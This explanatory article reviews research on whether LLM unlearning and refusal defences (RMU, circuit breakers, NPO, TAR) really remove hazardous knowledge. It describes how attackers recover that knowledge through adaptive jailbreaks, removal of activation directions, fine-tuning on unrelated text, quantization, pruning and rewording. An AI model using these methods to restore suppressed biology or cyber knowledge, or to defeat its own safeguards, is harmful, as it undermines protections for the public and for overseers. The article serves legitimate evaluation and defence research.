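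Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on an image classifier with and without this noise. Under a standard ten-step attack, accuracy was 65.4% without the noise and 70.3% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random runs, accuracy with the noise fell to 62.7%, slightly worse than without it. With a looser limit on pixel changes, an apparent gain of 9.7 percentage points became a loss of 6.4.

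They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but say that even the longer checklist may miss cases. A warning sign is therefore a good reason to doubt a test result, but finding none of the five only weakly supports it.

Athalye and colleagues also ask developers to try an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and within the agreed limits on access. They object to capping the number of steps an attack can take, because a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. A single successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but the failure of even a good adaptive attack doesn't prove that it can't be, since that would require ruling out every possible attack.

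### What 2,500 steps of gibberish can support

The token search that failed against the RMU version of Yi-34B also uses a gradient, here to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the attack uses the gradient only to pick promising replacements, which it then tries on the model. The method normally takes 500 steps, with 512 trials at each step, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

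Li and colleagues ran the attack for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor. They tested it on one question about biology and one about computer security. They call the experiment qualitative and describe the outcome as "a signal towards the resilience of RMU".

The run does support the narrow claim that someone who used this attack on these two questions, with this amount of computing, would have got nothing useful from the RMU model. The same attack got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, so the software was working and RMU stopped the attack.

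Two questions are very few, though. An attack that works on half of all such questions would still fail on two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures are consistent even with an attack that works on just over three-quarters of questions.

The bigger problem is that RMU leaves this attack with a gradient close to zero, which testing more questions would not fix. Dang and colleagues write that RMU "impedes the adversary's ability to determine optimal updates" and count this as an improvement in robustness. The work on image classifiers suggests that it is instead a reason to distrust the test. Of the three forms of obfuscation, RMU's effect is closest to a vanishing gradient, although it comes from activations collapsing to a single point rather than from a long chain of computations.

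RMU also differs from the rounding defence in the toy example, where the attacker could recover the direction by ignoring the rounding. With RMU, the model's output itself hardly depends on which token is added, so the trials at each step give the attacker little information either. Any inputs that bring out the knowledge are most likely to be among those that don't trigger the scrambling.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted the attack to search for text that would stop the model from recognising the hazardous topic, since the noise persists once it starts. The adapted attack recovered much of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, sometimes while the model's written answers were still gibberish. A tester who looked only at the written answers would have recorded those attacks as failures. Łucki and colleagues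 warn that unlearning methods based on noise can produce "misleadingly positive results" under the standard attack.

This also limits what the comparison with the original Yi-34B can show. That model refused the questions, but its activations were intact and its gradients were useful. The comparison therefore shows that the attack can overcome a refusal, but not that it could find knowledge hidden behind noise.

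Some later researchers have changed their tests accordingly. For example, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a way to stop models from writing toxic text, cites the reported failures of the standard attack against methods like RMU and uses the adapted version instead.

### Circuit breakers under a better attack

In the original tests of circuit breakers, an attack that could change the numbers encoding the input by any amount succeeded on only 15.7% of harmful requests for Mistral-7B and 9.6% for Llama-3-8B.

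Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low because attacks of this kind with no limit reach 100% in other fields. A lower figure is the third of the 2018 warning signs. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack in three ways, without tuning any of its settings. A different step rule and a more meaningful starting text raised the success rate to 57.2% for Mistral-7B and 51.7% for Llama-3-8B. They then collected 20 responses during each attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%.

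When the automatic classifier judges 20 responses, it has 20 chances to label a harmless one harmful. Schwinn and Geisler manually checked 20 responses and found one such mistake, though other responses to the same request were harmful. They also found that three of 20 responses the classifier had labelled harmless were harmful. The 100% success rate could be slightly too high, but the attack had already succeeded on more than half of the requests before they added the extra responses.

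Schwinn and Geisler give two caveats. The first is that the same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers (Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). The result therefore doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary safety training, only that they gave no measurable protection against this attack. The second is that the attacker must be able to set the numbers that encode the input, which a customer can't do through a chat window when the company keeps its model private. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack a realistic threat mainly for open-weight models, and otherwise a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

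The second caveat is now much weaker. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including circuit breakers. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried by changing only the text of the prompt. They used a second language model to propose prompts and trained it on a score for each result, so they didn't need gradients from the defended model. They also checked by hand that the successful attacks hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

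Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame the difference on testing against fixed lists of old prompts and running general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence. They think these habits make the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier. They did not test RMU, and their results don't show how much computing power an attack needs, because they assumed an attacker with plenty of it and asked only whether each defence could be broken.

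Human testers have got past both kinds of scrambling defence. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people using only a chat window succeeded more often than six automated attacks combined, by at least 19 percentage points against circuit breakers and by 25.6 against RMU. Two of the automated attacks had access to the models' weights, so the result resembles the second warning sign, in which attackers with less access do better. But the comparison is uneven, because the human testers could converse over several turns while the automated attacks had one message each. The testers also spent 240 hours on the RMU questions. They found it harder to recover biological knowledge from RMU than to get harmful answers from the other defended models, perhaps because they had no technical training in biosecurity.

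### Hidden weaknesses and hidden knowledge

An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always make an image classifier get it wrong, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack was flawed. The same reasoning doesn't always apply to a language model, because the model may really have lost a piece of knowledge or never had it. No attack can then extract that knowledge unless the attacker supplies it in the input.

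The third warning sign therefore applies better to circuit breakers than to RMU. The harmful requests used to test circuit breakers include things like threatening messages, which any fluent model can write, so when an unlimited attack mostly failed, it was reasonable to suspect the attack. If an unlimited attack failed to get specialist facts about viruses out of an RMU model, the attack could be faulty, or the facts could be gone.

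How much a failure says about removal depends on how often the same attack would succeed if the knowledge were still there. Suppose an evaluator begins by thinking it equally likely that a model's knowledge is gone or hidden. If it is gone, every attack fails. If it is hidden behind noise, suppose that the standard attack fails 95% of the time. After seeing the attack fail, the evaluator should put the probability that the knowledge is gone at

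0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

The test has moved the estimate by about one percentage point. If the evaluator instead uses an adaptive attack that fails on hidden knowledge only 10% of the time, the result is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 91%

These failure rates are invented. To estimate the real rates, someone would have to try each attack on scrambled models that are known to contain the knowledge. An undefended model, such as the original Yi-34B, can't be used instead, because it has no noise for the attack to overcome.

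Successful attacks are easier to interpret than failed ones. If a tester changes only the input and the model responds with correct facts that the input didn't contain, the facts must have been in the weights. In the tests of circuit breakers, however, success means that the model complied with a harmful request, not that it got the technical details right. Those successes show that the harmful behaviour survived the training, but they are weaker evidence about specialist knowledge. If an attack retrains the model, the retraining itself might have taught it the answers.

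A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works when the attack targets the way the defence works and has beaten other defences under the same conditions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this kind on its own method, MCU, which changes activations mainly along their minor components, the directions in which they vary least from text to text. The attacker has the original model and the forget set, and fine-tunes the defended model to match the original's activations on that set. The researchers then measure accuracy on held-out questions.

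Accuracy returned almost to its original level in a model treated with gradient ascent, and partly returned in one treated with a stronger rival method. It recovered least in the model treated with MCU. The paper's explanation is that an attacker can rebuild the main patterns that activations share across texts, but the minor components are too irregular to reconstruct. This failed attack is more informative than the 2,500-step run because it targeted the activations that the defence changes and worked against another method. But the same people designed the defence and chose the attack, and an outsider might think of a different attack. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

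## Does the knowledge return when the scrambling is undone?

Someone who has a model's weights can try to switch off the noise, rather than search for a prompt that avoids it, and then ask the question again. If their change adds no information about viruses, and the model then answers questions about viruses correctly, the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training the model on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. The recovered accuracy also has to exceed guessing, because a model that stops writing nonsense and starts picking letters at random will go from 0% to about 25% on a four-choice test even if it has none of the target knowledge.

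### Clearing the junk

RMU's noise is easy to see in the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU version of Zephyr-7B a question about virulence (a microbe's power to cause disease) and compared the tokens' activations at layer 7, the last layer that RMU trains. The first 22 tokens had varied activations. From token 23 on, where the word "virulence" began, nearly all the tokens had almost the same activation, apart from some formatting markers. The word had set off noise that lasted for the rest of the prompt, and the model couldn't recover even when the researchers wrote the opening of a correct answer for it.

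Harmless questions could trigger the gibberish too. When the researchers asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and was soon writing in fragments.

Because RMU pushes every dangerous text towards the same vector, a tester can estimate the direction of that vector and remove it. Two researchers tried this in an informal investigation in 2024. They ran dangerous prompts through the RMU model and the original, averaged the difference between the activations, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction r. They then ran the RMU model with each activation h replaced by

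h − (h·r)r

where h·r measures how far h extends along r. In the earlier toy example, RMU left two dangerous texts at (5.9, 8.1) and (6.1, 7.9), with the noise along (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves about (−0.11, 0.08) and (0.11, −0.08). These remainders are tiny, but they point in opposite directions. The upper layers rescale activations before using them, so they can tell the two texts apart again.

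The edit can't supply the answers itself. It is the same for every question, and all it does is delete part of each activation.

The edited model mostly wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on its computer security questions. Some of its fluent answers were still wrong. Asked about drug resistance in influenza, it replied that no relevant mutation was known, although the original model had named one.

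The two researchers concluded that RMU has a shallow mechanism and a deeper one. The shallow mechanism floods the activations with "junk", and removing the junk undoes it. The deeper mechanism keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed. The researchers suspected that this happens because RMU changes what neurons, the small units inside a feed-forward block, add to the activations but not what makes them fire. A neuron that once helped to answer dangerous questions may now add junk instead, and removing the junk wouldn't restore its old contribution. Their early checks of this idea were inconclusive.

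### RMU, NPO and refusal training

The edit's limitations may explain much of what looked like a deeper mechanism. When Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer instead of using one throughout, the RMU model scored 64.7% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Editing only the three layers that RMU had trained was enough to recover all of the knowledge, as far as multiple-choice questions can measure it.

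That result relied on a comparison with the original model. When the researchers estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, by contrasting dangerous prompts with other text, accuracy reached 52.5% using Wikipedia text and 54.6% using ordinary exam questions. The original model probably made the estimate of the noise more accurate. It could hardly have supplied the answers, because an average over many prompts doesn't store the answer to each question.

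Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B with two other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent, makes the right answers to dangerous questions less probable. The version they used has a second loss to protect other knowledge. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used to represent ordinary safety training, taught the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer.

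The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology in percent.

| What the tester changed | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Weights, by fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Weights, by fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Activations, by removing a direction at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| The prompt, by adding an opening found by search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
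| Weights, by deleting a small share of them | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Raw accuracy makes it hard to see how much came back, because guessing alone earns 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + 0.25(1 − k), so k is proportional to the accuracy minus 25 points. The share of the original model's knowledge that shows up in a test is therefore

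(accuracy − 25) / (64.4 − 25)

For the RMU model, this ratio is 4.9/39.4, or about 12%, before any tampering and 36.6/39.4, or about 93%, after ten examples. In the same test, NPO rises from 11% to 70% and DPO from 7% to 81%.

The ten examples came from harmless biology papers, so Łucki and colleagues can call them unrelated to the hazardous questions, but not to biology. Even so, the RMU model got about 400 more questions right after retraining on them, and ten harmless papers can't have taught it that many answers about hazardous biology. The result of retraining on five examples from the forget set is harder to interpret, because related facts might teach the model new answers as well as reveal what it already knew.

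The other changes could have taught the model even less. For the RMU model, the researchers deleted just 0.9% of the weights. They found the prompt opening with only six questions, then used it on the whole test. They also altered the spelling of the questions. Alterations at regular intervals made little difference, but when they used the model's activations to find where the noise began and changed the text there, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. This suggests that the noise depends largely on how particular words are written.

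The results for computer security were similar. RMU had lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 27.7%, and removing the noise directions brought it back to 41.6%. After correcting for guessing, this raised the model from 15% to 94% of its original knowledge, far more than the single-direction edit recovered.

### Why RMU came back so fully

RMU trains only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, leaving the other layers unchanged. Removing the noise direction at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. NPO and DPO spread their changes through the whole model, and editing any single layer brought accuracy to at most about 38%. NPO also directly penalises the right answer, whereas RMU's forget loss is minimised once the activation reaches its target, regardless of what the weights still store.

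Another reason, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, is that RMU's loss pushes each activation h in proportion to h − c·u, so it mostly changes the shared patterns that an attacker can rebuild. The paper's variant, RMU-MCU, uses only the minor components of h in its loss.

Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO's lower recovery, but general damage could explain part of it. NPO cut MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU, and removing directions from the NPO model cut it further, to 45.6%. A generally weaker model won't recover all of its biology knowledge when the suppression is removed. After training on 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models had recovered completely.

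Models treated with RMU don't always recover the most knowledge, either. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP biology before treatment. They then attacked each treated model by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for four of the methods, including two not discussed above, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning.

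| Method | No attack | Best attack on the prompt | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method, was applied here to hazardous biology knowledge. Prompt attacks recovered almost none of that knowledge, but tampering recovered about 91% of it after correcting for guessing, compared with 71% for RMU. The tampering included fine-tuning on biology papers, some from the forget set, so part of the rise could be new learning. But the best tampering attack on the untreated model raised its score by only one point, so a model that already knew the subject learned little from the papers.

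TAR resisted the attacks best, but it badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. The model's conversation grade was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency. Its low score under attack might therefore reflect either lost knowledge or an inability to express knowledge it still has.

### Rounding off the weights

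Developers often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This step, called quantization, needs no text. A weight stored in 4 bits, for example, can take only 16 values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization brings back much of what unlearning had hidden.

The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size:

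step = largest weight / 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved one weight from 30 to 34. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives.

Unlearning methods usually change a model's weights only slightly, to protect its other abilities. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can therefore produce nearly the same model as rounding the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that protect general ability kept 21% of the target knowledge on average at full precision, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

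Their result for RMU is less clear. On the novels, rounding raised the model's score for continuing passages word for word from 14.2 to 50.5 out of 100, and its score for answering questions from 0 to 29.3. The model had scored 99.8 and 59.4 before unlearning. But the unlearned model also scored 0 on the material it was meant to keep, so rounding partly repaired a broken model. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 and 28.9, so only the word-for-word score gives clear evidence that hidden knowledge returned.

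A small replication in 2026 gives stronger evidence. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about invented authors, whom the model couldn't have read about anywhere else. The average probability that the model gave to the right answers was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.067 after RMU, compared with 0.104 for a model that had never trained on the authors in the forget set. Rounding the unlearned model to 8 bits barely changed its average, but rounding it to 4 bits raised the average to 0.649.

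The replication also tested pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the RMU model's figure to 0.963. Setting weights to zero can't add facts about an imaginary novelist to a model, so nearly all of those facts must have survived RMU. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had changed the weights three to four times as much as RMU had. Its figure stayed lower, at 0.210 after 4-bit rounding and 0.333 after 20% pruning, but reached 0.935 after 30% pruning.

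*Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a two-week project on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found far less recovery. For NPO, 4-bit rounding closed 22% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, and 20% pruning closed 42%. For two other methods, compression never closed more than 3% of the gap unless it wrecked the model. The project left out RMU, which at this size either failed to remove the knowledge or made the model incoherent. In a check of 20 questions, the compressed NPO model didn't produce the forgotten names, titles or awards, even where compression had raised the probability of the right answer. A higher probability is evidence that the information remains, but it may not be enough for a user to extract it.

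Newer methods are designed to survive rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its models' WMDP scores stay about the same at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains a model so that the forgetting survives small changes to its final weights, and reports good results from updating only about 0.1% of the weights. These methods fix a problem for companies that release models for others to compress. But surviving one kind of compression isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed, as SimNPO's collapse at 30% pruning shows.

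### Rewording the question

People without access to the weights can change only the text they send. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, translated questions, turned them into poems, replaced technical terms, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. The largest gain they report, 1,750%, was in an LLMU model whose accuracy on computer security rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below chance. Accuracy could start so low because they counted a failure to choose a letter as wrong.

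For RMU, their results suggest that rewording made the model answer more often but not more accurately. Before rewording, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B got 14.6% of all the WMDP biology questions right and 39% of those it answered, so it answered about 37% of the questions. Translating the questions into Hindi, the most effective change, made it answer about 91% of them, but it got only 32% of those right. Its total accuracy doubled to 29.3%, a little above chance.

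After Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on general web text, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.3% for the original model. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for its original. A short training run on ordinary web pages could therefore restore knowledge that rewording had not recovered.

Later work shows how easily an evaluator who only varies the prompt could mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried similar rewordings on eight unlearning methods. Putting Hindi filler text before the question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, close to the original model's 66.5%, but nothing they tried made much difference to RMU or representation rerouting. They concluded that RMU shows "robust knowledge removal".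 But Łucki and colleagues had already recovered all the lost accuracy from an RMU version of the same Zephyr model by editing its activations.

Jang and colleagues argue that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge really show a model returning to the expected answer format. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. That explanation fits Doshi and Stickland's rewording results for RMU, but it can't explain a rise to 60% or more, because guesses wouldn't be right that often in any format.

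### Six unlearned models compared

An August 2026 comparison fine-tuned six publicly available unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which have even less connection to biology. It also tested removing a single noise direction. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. In the table, ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and IDK-AP trains a model to say "I don't know".

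| Method | WMDP biology at first | After removing a direction | After training on mathematics | MMLU before and after the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5 → 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3 → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6 → 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed rise | 44.3% | 54.7 → 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | No confirmed rise | 54.1% | 24.9 → 54.7% |
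| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3 → 41.1% |

Training on school mathematics restored about 92% of the RMU model's knowledge of hazardous biology, after correcting for guessing. This almost matches the 93% that Łucki and colleagues recovered in a different model using ten biology papers. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the recovery from removing the noise direction wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

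With gradient difference, however, the model's MMLU score began at chance and rose by 30 points, so the mathematics probably repaired a model that had stopped working altogether. Its knowledge of hazardous biology came back along with everything else.

A separate test was meant to remove the models' tendency to refuse. It worked cleanly only for the model trained with RMU and ILU, which went from refusing 98% of harmful requests to refusing none. That model's WMDP accuracy didn't improve, and a gain of more than 1.4 points can be ruled out, so whatever hides its knowledge is separate from its refusals.

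IDK-AP gained least from the mathematics, and removing a direction closed only 19% of the gap between it and the original model. Its training may have removed some knowledge or hidden it in a way that neither test undoes. Its MMLU score also dropped after the mathematics, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

The comparison also covered what the RMU model wrote about questions whose answers had changed after the direction edit. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of these texts. It didn't support the chosen letter in 23%, and it contradicted the letter or made no sense in 37%. The share with contradictory or senseless reasoning was also 37% for questions the RMU model had got right all along, but about 7% for the original model. Much of the confusion therefore came from RMU and not from the edit, though the samples were small.

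Łucki and colleagues saw a similar split in Zephyr-7B, where some prompt openings made the RMU model fluent but often wrong and overconfident. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much help a restored model could give. None of these experiments tested whether a restored model could plan a long task or work out why a step had failed, so they don't show how much of that ability returns with the facts.

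## Was the knowledge still there, or did the test teach it again?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a model that answers correctly after a recovery experiment may have learned the answers during the experiment. This is clearly a risk when the training text contains the answers, but related text could also help the model work them out, and practice on similar questions could make it better at spotting which of four options the question writer meant to be right. The ten harmless biology papers that got Łucki and colleagues' RMU model answering correctly again were too few to teach it hundreds of answers. Many recovery experiments use more text, or text closer to the subject, which makes it harder to rule out that the model learned the answers from the training.

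### Relearning from text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid teaching the knowledge again by fine-tuning unlearned models only on text that contained no direct answer to any test question. They call this benign relearning.

One of their tests used TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a small model trained on the set and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten questions, leaving out every one that mentioned certain book titles. Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model continued a list of one author's books with "Tensor Law". Afterward, it gave the right title, *Le Petit Sultan*. In a similar test on the Harry Potter novels, they left every sentence containing "Hermione" or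 "Granger" out of the fine-tuning text. The unlearned model had called the character "Emily", but it named her correctly after fine-tuning. The missing words came back in more than 70% of attempts after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

To test for hazardous knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs based on public articles. Another language model then graded its answers to 70 WMDP questions, shown without their options, on a scale from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent had lowered the average grade to 1.27, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.2. Of their results, this is the most open to the objection that the test taught the knowledge again. General knowledge about influenza can improve an answer about influenza, so a higher grade doesn't show that the model recovered a particular forgotten fact.

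Their toy experiment is much harder to explain as the test reteaching the knowledge. The researchers trained a model to memorise long lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the original lists had contained seven copies of the pair, the model produced it again in 100% of tests after 17 steps. With three copies it did so in 23%, and with one copy it never did. "Mark" never appeared in the fine-tuning text, so the difference must come from what the model had stored before.

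Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, especially if they knew which layer RMU had scrambled, but they couldn't get the model to complete sentences about the material RMU had targeted.

Later work tested which kinds of text bring knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, sorts relearning texts by how close they are to the forgotten topic, down to paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" filler, and its results seemed to show that closer texts work better. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that the sets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. When they gave every text the same number of steps and used the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler worked about as well as text about the books. Filler can't teach a model about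 Harry Potter, so this suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. However, the experiment measured overlap in wording with the original model's answers, which could rise a little just because a broken model starts writing normal sentences again.

Their test on TOFU avoids that weakness, because it counts a success only if the model writes a forgotten author's full name. One training set asked for the names of other authors, in the same form as the test questions. The other asked different questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, so it contained the names the model was supposed to have lost. Yet the first set restored more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored none. If relearning were ordinary teaching, the second set should have restored more names than the first. The model seems to have lost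 the habit of answering that form of question, and rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning made the names much harder to bring back.

### The case that recovery tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that many tests add substantial information to the model, and that published results may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works.

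Their first experiment uses Phi-1.5, a small model that can't have known TOFU's invented authors because it was released before TOFU existed. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on questions they had held back. Its accuracy rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions, patterns that let a model pick the right option without knowing anything about the author. For example, an invented name might suit an invented birthplace. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might easily mistake it for hidden knowledge.

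They make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found an opening of 100 tokens that raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to about 54%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such an opening can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

while recording the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the opening is large enough to hold the answers. But the search that produced it used only six questions, and it's hard to see where the answers to more than 1,200 others could have come from except the model's weights.

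To show that a prompt can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them. They used this model and seven of the questions to search for a prompt opening, then put that opening before the questions they gave to an untouched copy of the same Llama. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge, which is possible, but small models often fail to use all the knowledge they contain, and the opening may have helped this one use what it had already learned. The experiment could distinguish between these explanations only if the untouched model were known to lack knowledge of the subject, as Phi-1.5 did with TOFU.

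The third complaint is about answer formats, and the evidence for it is strong. With the optimised opening, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the researchers looked at which letter it rated most probable, but 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. Fine-tuning restored much more accuracy when they scored answers by letter than when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO. In another test, they looked for the shortest string that would make a model write the right answer, and divided the answer's length by the string's, so a higher ratio means that less prompting was needed. On WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, RMU hides knowledge better than NPO does, whereas Łucki and colleagues found the reverse with multiple-choice questions.

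Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the different ways people will use the model. They want evaluators to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and to report results for several answer formats side by side. They also recommend testing for memorised text as an extra check. If a model still reproduces a passage from a very short prompt, the unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

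Asking about the same subject in a different format can expose hidden knowledge without any retraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a model that takes pictures as well as text. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to 4.5% on classification questions that showed a picture of a subject the model was meant to forget, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% on text-only questions about the same subjects. The researchers changed only the form of the question between the two tests, so they can't have taught the model the answers.

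### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

Before Feng and colleagues published their critique, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had designed an experiment that keeps teaching and recovery apart. They start from a definition of removal:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much you can learn about one variable from another.

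Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the true year, or 1949. In a thought experiment, there are many versions of history, half with each year. Someone trains a model on the writings of each version, then makes every model unlearn the fact. An examiner with unlimited skill studies one model's weights and guesses which history it came from. If the unlearning removed the fact, the examiner can do no better than chance, and the mutual information between the weights and the year is 0. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but that variation is unrelated to the year. If the examiner always guessed right, the weights would hold 1 bit about the year, the maximum for two equally likely answers. If the examiner was right nine times in ten, they would hold at least 0.53 bits.

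The definition depends only on the weights, so the model's answers don't matter. Suppose unlearning made a model reply "1949" in every possible history where the truth was 1948, and "1948" where it was 1949. The model would always be wrong, but its weights would still hold the full bit of information about the date. The definition also covers only facts that nobody could guess. A model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out most years as its founding date, and unlearning the exact date won't change that.

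Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. The developer collects facts that can't be guessed from one another, splits them at random into two groups, T and V, and applies unlearning to both. The tester then retrains the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, any accuracy above the level of guessing must come from knowledge still in the weights. Retraining on T can restore answers about V because unlearning usually hides all the target facts in a similar way, so a model that starts answering questions about T again is likely to do the same for V.

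This removes the need to keep the training set tiny. In most of their experiments Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V, from each of four datasets:

- Years, which covers events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- WMDP-Deduped, a set of 785 WMDP questions on biology and computer security. Aggressive filtering removed questions that overlapped or tested a skill.
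- MMLU, with its subjects sorted into ten groups that have little in common. The tester retrained on four groups and measured accuracy on a fifth.
- Random Birthdays, made of random names and years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

The experiments tested three unlearning methods, which were RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, and the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single format.

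### What the 88% means

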